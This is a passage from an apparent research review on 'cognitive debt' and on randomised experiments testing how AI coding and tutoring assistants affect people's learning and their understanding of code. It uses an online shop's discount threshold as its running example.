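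Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt:

| Debt | What is wrong | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | The code is hard to change | Five copies of the discount function, each slightly different |
| Cognitive debt | The team no longer shares an adequate understanding of the system | Nobody knows why the threshold is 166 |
| Intent debt | Nobody has recorded the goals, limits and reasons behind the system | No document mentions the customs limit |

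Each debt can make the others worse. Without a record of the customs limit, new staff can't learn the reason for the threshold, and staff who don't know the reason can't write it down. They are also more likely to make clumsy changes, which add to the technical debt. Storey expects AI to help mainly with the code. An agent could merge the shop's five discount functions into one in a few minutes, which would tidy the code without improving the team's understanding of it.

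Researchers do not yet agree on what cognitive debt means. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) uses the term for a loss of recall, comprehension and ownership that builds up when an AI does a person's work. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces a similar usage to Kosmyna and colleagues' study of essay writing, which concerned students' declining ability to do tasks on their own. Storey applies the term to a team and its knowledge of one system.

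*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review that Storey co-wrote, defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between what an individual or team understands and what they need to understand for current or future work. The review points out that a gap in one person's understanding need not be a problem if a colleague can fill it.

Suppose the shop's software has ten parts. Ana understands parts 1 to 4, Ben understands parts 4 to 7, and Chloe understands parts 7 to 10. If Ben leaves, nobody on the team understands parts 5 and 6, so the team has a cognitive debt as soon as its work involves those parts. Ana and Chloe are still as skilled as before. Conversely, Ana could lose the skill of writing functions by hand without adding to the team's debt.

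The remedies differ too. Ana can regain her skill by practising on any program, but practice on other programs won't tell the team what Ben knew. Storey recommends walkthroughs, in which developers explain code they did not write, and conversations with people before they leave. Naur's advice to start afresh now takes much less work to follow, and Storey also suggests that a team could recover its understanding by having an agent rebuild a feature with a different design.

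Storey accepts that nobody has ever understood the whole of a large system, and cites a 1988 field study by Curtis and colleagues that found understanding spread across many people. A team needs enough shared understanding to change the system safely, and its members need to know who knows what. Having someone who understands each part isn't enough. If Ana knows the discount rules and Chloe knows the customs forms, they will keep the threshold right only if they talk to each other. Storey therefore considers it a warning sign when team members lose track of what the others know and turn to AI individually.

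Much code was opaque long before AI, as Weizenbaum's patchworks and Naur's compiler show. Programmers have long used libraries they did not fully understand and copied solutions from the web. Storey says, as do Tavantzis and colleagues, that AI has mainly changed how fast the gap can grow. People also may not notice what they are missing. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who adopted an AI's answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong.

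The evidence that cognitive debt affects whole teams is still thin. Storey describes one team of students, and nobody knows how they would have done without AI. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions by practitioners, who presumably wrote about the problem because they had noticed it. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately did not estimate how common it is. Other researchers have begun to measure comprehension in experiments, but mostly in individuals working on small tasks.

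Some debt is also worth having. A team that plans to throw a prototype away next month needs to understand very little of it, so it has very little debt by Tavantzis and colleagues' definition. A benefits office that will run its software for twenty years needs to understand much more, but it can't know exactly how much because it doesn't know what changes future laws will require.

### Could an AI system hold the theory?

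Perhaps a team doesn't need to carry the theory in its heads if an AI system can explain the program whenever someone asks. Naur would have rejected this, since he thought the theory was inextricably bound to human beings. But software now recognises faces and tunes well, and Naur gave both as examples of things that nobody can reduce to rules. Developers trained the software on examples without writing down the criteria, so machines can sometimes acquire knowledge that people cannot put into rules.

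Some recent papers reverse Naur's view. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next, the theory of a program must be kept outside their minds, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect and test it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that well-written natural language conveys a theory very effectively.

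An experiment by Martin Monperrus at KTH in Stockholm gives this some support. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), he had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Anthropic's Claude Code built an agent from the specification, and that agent then built another from the same text. An engineer can read the specification in under five minutes.

However, many developers have built coding agents, so the model probably had most of the information it needed before it read the specification. It could not have had the history of one particular shop, so if a specification of that shop's software left out the customs limit, an agent rebuilding the software from it might keep 166 without a reason or replace it with a rounder number.

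An agent asked about the threshold might still guess at the reason, and guess wrong. It could notice that 90% of 166 is just under 150 and suggest that the shop's bank requires an extra identity check for payments above 150. This explanation fits every line of the function and would even account for why the code never checks the customer's country. But the code ignores the country only because all the shop's first customers lived abroad.

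The mistake makes no difference until something changes. If customs raise their limit to 200, the shop should move the threshold to 222. A programmer who believes the agent's explanation will leave it at 166, and customers abroad will miss out on savings. Running the function won't show which explanation is true, because both predict the same discounts.

Explanations of what a program does are easier to check than explanations of why it was written that way. If an agent says that orders above 166 get a smaller discount, anyone can try one. Tests can check many such statements, and machine-checked proofs can cover every possible order, but neither can establish why someone chose 166. That takes evidence from outside the program, such as an old email, a customs notice or the memory of a former employee. Dates can rule out some explanations. If the agent says the threshold was chosen because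 of the bank's identity check, but the bank introduced that check two years after the threshold first appeared in the code, the explanation must be false. A second agent's agreement adds little if it has seen only the same code.

When an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody to ask about it. Unless somebody saved the original instructions and plans, an agent answering questions a year later has only the code to work from, like any other reader. It may also give a sensible reason for a number that was chosen arbitrarily. Storey warns that such explanations can give a team the appearance of understanding and make cognitive debt harder to detect. The team may then have to trust the explanation as Rosenberg's users had to trust the program.

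Researchers could use Naur's three abilities to test whether explanations give people real understanding. Programmers would study an agent's explanation and then, without the agent, predict the program's behaviour in new cases and design a change. People who know the program well could judge the designs, as group A judged group B's. But programmers who believed a false reason for 166 would pass any such test that didn't involve customs.

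A team could also test an agent on questions the team can already answer. It might pick twenty unusual numbers in its code whose reasons somebody still remembers, and see how many the agent explains correctly. If the agent gets eighteen right, the team has some grounds for trusting its explanations of the numbers nobody remembers the reasons for. The team should expect a lower score on those, though, since remembered reasons are probably better documented than forgotten ones.

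## Experiments on learning and working without AI afterwards

A person who finishes a task with an AI system's help may have learned to do the task or only to ask the AI for help. To find out which, researchers randomly assign about half of their participants to use AI, then take it away and give everyone the same test. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in test scores is probably due to the AI and not to existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't.

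### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A library is ready-made code that programmers use in their own programs. Trio lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a warehouse computer.

Participants were asked to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then code that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, web search and at most 35 minutes. Half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers paid a flat $150 and told people to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, which tested their understanding of Trio's main ideas and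 their ability to read code that used it and find faults in such code.

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged about 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The averages differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people who worked without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur in only about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010).

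The AI users were slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be chance, partly because some of them spent up to eleven minutes composing questions to the assistant. All of them finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI users showed a clear gain in speed and an even larger loss on the quiz, but many of the people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study. In two pilots, 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to a platform where they could record screens.

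The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people learn to find faults by making mistakes. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median AI user ran into one. For example, a programmer who forgets `await` before an instruction to pause gets a warning and a timer that doesn't pause, and she learns what the word does by fixing the error. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. If it holds up, AI users learn least about debugging, which a supervisor has to do when an agent gets stuck.

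More than half of the participants reported seven or more years of coding and only four had three years or fewer, though some press accounts call them junior developers. They were beginners only at Trio, so the experiment shows a failure to acquire skill rather than deskilling. On average, people without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

The assistant was also much less capable than the coding agents of 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because using agents takes less thought. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. An agent that finishes in two minutes could also leave people more time to study what it did.

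### Ways of using AI that may preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
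| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a few questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who had the AI write code and then asked it questions about that code otherwise worked almost exactly like the delegators. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did about as well on the quiz as people who pasted it.

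The experiment randomly assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose how to use it, so the results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. A curious or able programmer is more likely both to ask about concepts and to do well on a quiz. The groups are also tiny, and one unusual person can change the average of a group of two. The twelve people in the three high-scoring patterns, who were the more successful half of the AI users, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as everyone who worked without AI, including the weakest members of that group.

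Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which people to steer towards a particular way of using the same tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found six such experiments. In four of them, steering people towards hints, explanations or note-taking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. There was no gain in the other two. In one, programming students learned about as much from ordinary ChatGPT as from a tutor that guided them. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

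A small trial of programming practice also favours guidance. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a plain chatbot, an AI teacher and a guided environment in which learners had to write, run and debug code. When the 54 participants worked on two new problems a week later, the guided group had improved the most. Because every group used AI, the trial can't show whether participants would have learned more without it.

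### A tutor that withholds the answer

One of the four successful experiments took place at a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students in sessions that covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. One group practised with textbook and notes. A second also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

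The GPT Base students did 48% better than the students without AI during practice, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which they took without AI. These percentages are relative, so if the students without AI averaged 60 marks on the exam, the GPT Base students averaged about 50. The GPT Tutor students did 127% better in practice, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* reports that they did about the same on the exam as the students without AI.

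The tutor therefore avoided most of the harm, but its students apparently learned no more than they would have from their notes. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both versions were a great success. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, GPT Base users copied wrong answers without understanding them and misjudged how much they had learned. Today's models would give far fewer wrong answers, but students who copy correct answers still don't learn how to find them.

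### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse without AI because they stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 people online to solve 15 fraction problems. The first were as easy as 5/6 − 1/3, and later ones were as hard as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). About half the people, chosen at random, had a GPT-5 assistant for the first twelve problems. It already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems unaided. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

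On those three problems, people who had used the assistant got 57% right and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout got 74% right and skipped 11%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the assistant helped weak solvers solve at least three. They excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and 6 of the 191 who had the assistant.

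They corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone on easy fractions first and using those results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave people without AI a sidebar of worked solutions, which disappeared when the assistant did. The gap in accuracy shrank, with AI users getting 71% right against 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions. Those who had used AI got 76% right against 89% for the others, and skipped 8% against 1%. Across the three experiments, there is fairly consistent evidence that people do worse after using AI, and patchier evidence that they give up more often.

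Most people with AI in the second experiment said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. But the few who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, far more than the people who never had it. Since neither of these groups had used the assistant, those who ignored it were presumably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, even though the easy pretest hadn't shown a significant difference. This might also explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

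The people who worked alone may have done better on the test because they had just solved a dozen problems, while many of the others had only read answers. A quarter of an hour is too short for anyone to have forgotten fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Instant answers may make ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never struggle alone may not discover what they are capable of. The experiments can't separate these explanations. Everyone also took the test immediately, so the effect may have worn off by the evening.

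### When AI helps people learn

In their own trial, Contractor and Reyes found that AI improved learning. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a second test a week later, they were 3.9 points ahead, although that result is less certain (p = 0.068). Rule-breaking on the first test may explain about a fifth of the immediate gain, but nobody broke the rules on the second.

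Contractor and Reyes explain the result with a model in which students learn from both reading and writing. AI makes reading more productive when it acts as a tutor. If it also writes the essay, students lose the reward for writing a good one, so they put less effort into both reading and writing. In the paper's illustration, which sets every quantity in the model to 1, a student without AI gains 5 units of knowledge. If AI makes each unit of reading effort yield 50% more, a student who still writes the essay gains 7.5 units, but one who has AI write it gains only 3.25. AI would have to double the yield of reading for a student who has it write the essay to learn as much as a student without AI.

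The students' behaviour fits the model. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% used it purely to do the work for them. This group handed in highly rated essays on the day, but their advantage had disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later. As in the other studies, the students chose how to use the AI.

The circumstances also favoured learning. Students with and without AI spent the same time studying, whereas Shen and Tamkin had told their programmers to hurry. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside a laboratory may use AI mainly to save time. The kind of learning may matter as well. A chatbot can explain gene editing to a student who will be tested on it, but a programmer learning to find faults probably needs to find some herself.

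The best-known trials are not enough to conclude that AI generally harms learning. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests without AI (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many researchers in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about the ordinary chatbots and agents that people use at work.

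Some trials found no clear effect in either direction. In a trial with 573 participants, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*) trained consultants in ChatGPT and gave them data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT did better on the tasks, but the researchers found no evidence that they could answer technical questions better without it afterwards. They learned little from work that they couldn't have done without ChatGPT, which is a loss only if someone later relies on them to have that knowledge.

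An employer who sees only assisted work could easily overestimate how well someone would do without AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a board game experiment in which players with AI help did better while they had it but had no reliable advantage afterwards. The players who did best with AI tended to do somewhat worse without it. They still rated their own unaided play more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs.

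### Effects that last longer

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, and there is less evidence on whether the losses persist. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored higher than those who didn't on a coding task (89% against 69%) but lower on a recall test straight afterwards (41% against 53%). The recall gap was the same size 48 hours later, so the students who used AI had taken in less but didn't forget it any faster.

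*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of randomised studies, describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower. This shows that an early loss can last for weeks, but it does not show what happens to people who use AI every day for months.

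In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly gave two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI drafting assistant and followed all of them for three months. By the end, the assistant had raised the quality of drafts by 0.38 standard deviations, as judged by attorneys who didn't know who had used it. All the lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Among those with at least seven years' experience, lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain, and according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, AI use led to more high scores and more low scores in this group.

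The economist David Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). The evidence on junior lawyers is too thin to support such a general claim. Only 24 of them did the unaided review, and 7 of those had worked without AI (*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, 2026, a summary on a Korean programmers' forum). With groups of 17 and 7, chance could shift the difference by almost 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the researchers could have missed a gain as large as the senior lawyers'. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Google also built the assistant, paid for the study and employed all of Autor's co-authors.

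The senior lawyers' gain still suggests that three months of AI use need not erode an expert's judgement. Experienced programmers showed no such benefit in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but they were learning an unfamiliar library, while the lawyers were doing work they already knew. Experience may help people learn from AI's work only where they already know enough to judge it.

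## Experiments on whether people understand code they had AI write

A programmer can know a language well and still not understand a program that an agent just wrote for her. Shen and Tamkin tested what people had learned about Trio, a library they might use again. Other researchers have studied whether people understand a specific program they had just written or changed with AI.

### How researchers measure comprehension

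Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they infer how much someone understands from that person's performance on a task. Four kinds of task matter most here, and the online shop's discount function can illustrate all of them. The function gives no discount below 100, 10% off from 100 to 166, and 5% off above that.

In a recall task, the programmer has to say what was in the code without looking at it, for example whether her version contained `0.10 * total` or the equivalent `total / 10`. In a prediction task, she has to say what would happen if someone deleted the first check. The correct answer is that orders below 100 would get 10% off too. In an error-finding task, the researcher secretly changes `total < 100` to `total <= 100`, so that an order of exactly 100 loses its discount, and times how long she takes to notice. In an extension task, she adds a new rule, such as a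 larger discount for members, and the researcher checks whether the new rule works and the old ones still do.

The same person can do well on one task and badly on another. Someone may remember the wording of a line without knowing what it does. A skilled reader who has never seen the function can predict what deleting a check would do. Extending the code is the closest task to real work, but the result also depends on the quality of the original code. None of these tasks would show whether a person knows why the threshold is 166.

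Some measures of comprehension are also better than others. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior engineers agree on a ranking of eight short pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. They then gave 44 students tasks on the same code and compared 14 measures with the engineers' ranking. The time students took to work out what the code would do with a given input matched the ranking best. Students' own ratings of difficulty matched it only weakly, and questions about the form of the code, such as how many loops it contained, didn't match it at all. These results are better evidence about which measures pick out difficult code than about which pick out people who understand a program.

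Until recently, researchers rarely studied how well people understood their own code. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019. Most used code that the researchers had written or taken from open-source projects, and only one required participants to bring code they had written themselves. Teachers sometimes questioned students about their own programs, but researchers mostly assumed that people who had written a program understood it. Such studies were also hard to run, because a researcher who lets fifty people write their own programs needs fifty different sets of questions within minutes.

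### Building a game with an agent or a chatbot

AI has made that assumption doubtful, but it has also made the questions easier to write. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and win by filling a row or column. The students had up to 50 minutes. Afterwards, a language model filled in question templates with pieces of each student's code.

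Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each change. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and was instructed to give at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write or adapt most of the game themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Balepur and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help, rather than AI with no AI, partly because people who are supposed to work without AI often use it anyway.

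The agent users finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. But they did much worse on the twelve comprehension questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002). The gap varied a great deal with the kind of question:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
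| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Guessing between two pieces of code would be right half the time, so the agent users barely recognised their own programs. This result is the most striking, but it also depends most on memory, and a programmer can look up what is in her code. Not knowing what a piece of the code is for is more serious, and the agent users did clearly worse on that question even though it showed them the code.

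Agent users did as well as chatbot users at predicting the effect of a change, so the experiment gives no evidence that they were worse at this important part of comprehension. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how their web page behaved without knowing its code. For example, one question asked what would happen without the instruction that centred the page, which anyone who knows some web design could answer about a page they hadn't made.

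The agent users also had more code to understand. Their main files averaged 125 lines, against 83 for the chatbot users, and among agent users, those with shorter files scored higher. Part of the gap may therefore come from the amount of code rather than from who wrote it. This distinction would matter little to an employer, since using agents tends to produce more code.

Before the task, everyone took a short quiz on web programming. Chatbot users with higher quiz scores tended to make better games, but this wasn't true of agent users because nearly all of their games were good. In both groups, the students who knew more beforehand understood their code better. A teacher or manager looking only at the finished games could have picked out the stronger programmers among the chatbot users but not among the agent users.

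Balepur and colleagues also found that nearly 80% of the agent users' prompts simply copied the requirements. Students who described what they wanted in terms of the code scored 74% on the comprehension questions, against 65% for those who copied. The seven students who accepted changes file by file scored 78%, still below the average chatbot user, and the six who let changes through by sending another prompt scored 62%. As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the students chose these habits themselves, and those who accepted changes file by file had also done better on the earlier quiz.

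### Does weaker comprehension make code harder to extend?

Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games with coloured symbols, a reset button and another way to win, by taking all four corners. Everyone now had the chatbot. If agent users understood their code less well, they would probably struggle.

The students who had used the agent did about as well as the others. In Balepur and colleagues' summary model, agent users scored 3.8 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −16 to +24). But when the researchers controlled for how many requirements each student's first game had met, agent users scored lower. They conclude that the agent had two opposite effects. In the model, better starting code raised agent users' scores by 17.7 points and weaker comprehension lowered them by 20.4, while neither effect explains another 6.5 points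 in agent users' favour.

This explanation is plausible, but the control should be interpreted cautiously because the agent changed the quality of the first game. Suppose that strong students score 90 on the first game with the chatbot and 100 with the agent, while weak students score 60 with the chatbot and 90 with the agent. Suppose also that the agent has no effect on the extension task, where strong students score 80 and weak students score 50 whichever tool they used before.

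With equal numbers of strong and weak students, both groups then average 65 on the extension, correctly showing that the agent made no difference. But a researcher who looks only at students who scored 90 on the first game will be comparing strong students who used the chatbot with weak students who used the agent, so the agent will seem to lower extension scores by 30 points. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, but controlling for something that happened afterwards can undo that.

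Balepur and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for the students' quiz scores. What remains of it is mainly because twelve multiple-choice questions can't measure ability perfectly. The estimated effect of comprehension has a similar weakness, since nobody assigned students to understand their code well or badly, and those who understood it may simply have been better programmers.

Other details of the task favoured one group or the other. The chatbot users had an advantage because they had already spent up to 50 minutes with the chatbot, while the agent users had only a five-minute warm-up. But any student whose first game couldn't detect a win lost several points on the extension, which favoured the agent users. The safest conclusion is that the agent users' weaker comprehension caused no visible loss on one short extension of a small program. They might do worse on a change where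 good starting code helps less, but this experiment can't show that.

### Searching for planted errors

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig gave three small Java programming tasks to 35 students, academics and professional developers. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, convert percentages into grades, and calculate invoices. Each participant wrote one program by hand, produced one with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task participants did in each way. This crossover design compares participants with themselves, so a difference between hand-written and AI-produced code can't come from one group being more able than the other.

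The researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and asked participants to find them without any other tools. They put four errors in each of the participants' own two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the task the participants had only read about, so that nobody could assume the number was always the same.

| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Unseen |
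|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent on the program | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of found errors that people said they noticed from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | n/a |

People checked their hand-written code 20% faster than their AI-produced code and found 11% more of the errors. After adjusting for the task, the order and the participants' experience, the researchers estimated that people needed 21.7% less time per error in hand-written code than in AI-produced code (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be trivial or large. People also needed 52.3% less time per error in their AI-produced code than in code they had not seen before (p < 0.001), which is a bigger and much more certain difference. Writing prompts, reading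 the answers and fitting them together evidently taught people a good deal about the code, though probably less than writing it would have.

Much of the advantage of hand-written code may come from memory. People found 124 of the 140 errors planted in the hand-written programs, about 74 of them because they remembered the original line. In the AI-produced programs they found 112 of 140, about 38 of them from memory. Excluding the errors people remembered, they found about 76% of the rest in hand-written code and 72% in AI-produced code. This calculation is rough, since the remembered errors may also have been the easiest to find, but it suggests that people could reason about both kinds of program about equally well and mainly remembered their own better. Oertel and colleagues accept that their task may partly measure recall, but argue that this doesn't invalidate their results, because memory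 and comprehension both contribute to cognitive debt.

Participants took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average to write a program by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds to produce one with the AI chat. When they had used the chat, they took half a minute longer to look for errors and missed more of them. In a real program, one missed error could take up much more time than the ten minutes saved.

People who relied heavily on the AI took longer to find each error in their AI-produced code. The researchers measured reliance in two ways: the share of the final code that came from the AI's answers, and the share of the task description that participants had copied into their prompts. People with high values on either measure were slower, and those with high values on both were even slower. People who rated themselves as more experienced with AI tools also took longer. The researchers had not planned this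 analysis, and participants chose how much to rely on the AI, so weaker or less interested programmers may have copied more.

The choice of AI model may also have affected the results. For privacy reasons, the researchers ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, on their own computers. When they gave it only the description of the grade task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials. Participants had to find out what was wrong, and five said that making mistakes during the programming tasks had later helped them find errors. With a stronger model, they might have pasted in a correct answer and learned less, but the code might also have been closer to what they expected and therefore easier to understand.

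Participants were partly aware of the difference. In interviews, all of them said that they generally understand AI-generated code less well than their own. But when they rated their understanding of the two programs they had just produced, 18 of 33 gave both the same rating. Those who gave lower ratings tended to take longer to find errors. This awareness did not make them more careful, though. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, which one described as "tests pass, zap, done", and screen recordings showed no clear difference in how much participants tested the two programs.

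### Changing a program that other people wrote

Programmers usually work on existing code, and the results for that kind of work are weaker. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students a sports web application of 3,818 lines and asked them to add two similar features. The students built the first feature without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They had 30 minutes for each feature and answered questions about the application after each one.

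With Copilot, students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the work in half the time. Their comprehension scores hardly changed, at 52% without Copilot and 48% with it (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored only 5 points on the comprehension questions. Another passed nine tests but got no points on questions about the effect of removing parts of the code.

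The lack of a difference in scores is hard to interpret. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application. That familiarity should have raised their scores, and may have hidden some harm from Copilot. Tiredness could have lowered them. The sample was also so small that Qiao and colleagues could easily have missed a real drop of two points out of 15. They warn against reading their result as evidence that comprehension and performance are independent.

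They also compared the eight students who understood the application best after using Copilot with the other seven. The stronger group looked back at the code after writing or inserting something 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others, and spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 24% for the others. Checking code may help people understand it, or people who understand code may be better able to check it.

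Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used an even larger program, an online shop with 247 files. They asked 21 students to add a way for customers to register. Eleven could use ChatGPT, and ten could use only ordinary web pages. Then everyone had to add a login function without help. The researchers tested comprehension with multiple-choice questions and by asking students to sketch how the program's parts fitted together.

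Average comprehension was almost the same in both groups, at 0.59 with AI and 0.62 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alakmeh and colleagues argue that these averages hide important differences between people. They sorted the students into three types:

| Type | Students | Comprehension | Finished first task | Finished second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient: understand, plan and write the change themselves | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 3 |
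| Understanding-gated: understand and plan, but need AI to write the code | 10 | 0.76 | 3 | 0 |
| AI-steered: need AI for all of it | 8 | 0.36 | 4 | 0 |

The low score of the AI-steered students doesn't show that AI reduced their comprehension. The researchers created the types after the experiment, partly from the comprehension results, so a student who drew a poor sketch was more likely to be put in this group. Three of the eight had worked on the first task without AI, so ChatGPT's help that day can't explain why they didn't understand the program. Years of using AI may have left them unable to work without it, as Alakmeh and colleagues suspect, or they may have been inexperienced.

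The ten students who understood the program but couldn't change it drew good sketches and answered the questions well, yet seven of them failed to finish the first task. They got stuck on details such as how the database library worked. Understanding a system therefore doesn't replace the skill to change it, though a programmer with an agent may need less of that skill.

These two studies measured something different from the two that found a loss, so the results don't contradict each other. Balepur et al. and Oertel et al. asked people about code that they had either written or handed over to AI. The chatbot users and the people who wrote by hand had thought about almost every line. Qiao et al. and Alakmeh et al. asked mainly about an existing program, and nobody can learn thousands of lines in half an hour or even two hours. Even people without AI understood only part of it, so there was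 less understanding to lose by using AI.

The amount of work people handed over may matter as well. The gap was large where an agent wrote nearly the whole game and smaller where people had to correct a weak model's answers. This fits the idea that the more people work on code, the better they understand it. But the two experiments also differed in tasks, participants and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Researchers could test the idea by randomly assigning people to write none, half or all of the same program.

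### Small programs, short delays and no measure for teams

All four experiments differ greatly from work on the software that companies and public offices depend on. The game had about a hundred lines of main code, and each Java task needed a single function. People who lose track of a program this small can reread it in a few minutes. They can't do that with a million lines, so a similar gap in comprehension could do much more damage. Most participants were students, who may have less experience judging code they did not write. They also used models that are now well behind the best. Today's agents leave people fewer mistakes to correct, and so perhaps fewer reasons to look at the code.

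Participants also took the tests within a couple of hours of producing the code. If people who write code by hand do better mostly because they remember it, their advantage may fade, and after a year they may know little more about a program than someone who had AI write it. But a small loss of understanding could add up if a programmer accepts several changes a day and never goes back to them. No experiment has followed people for long enough to find out.

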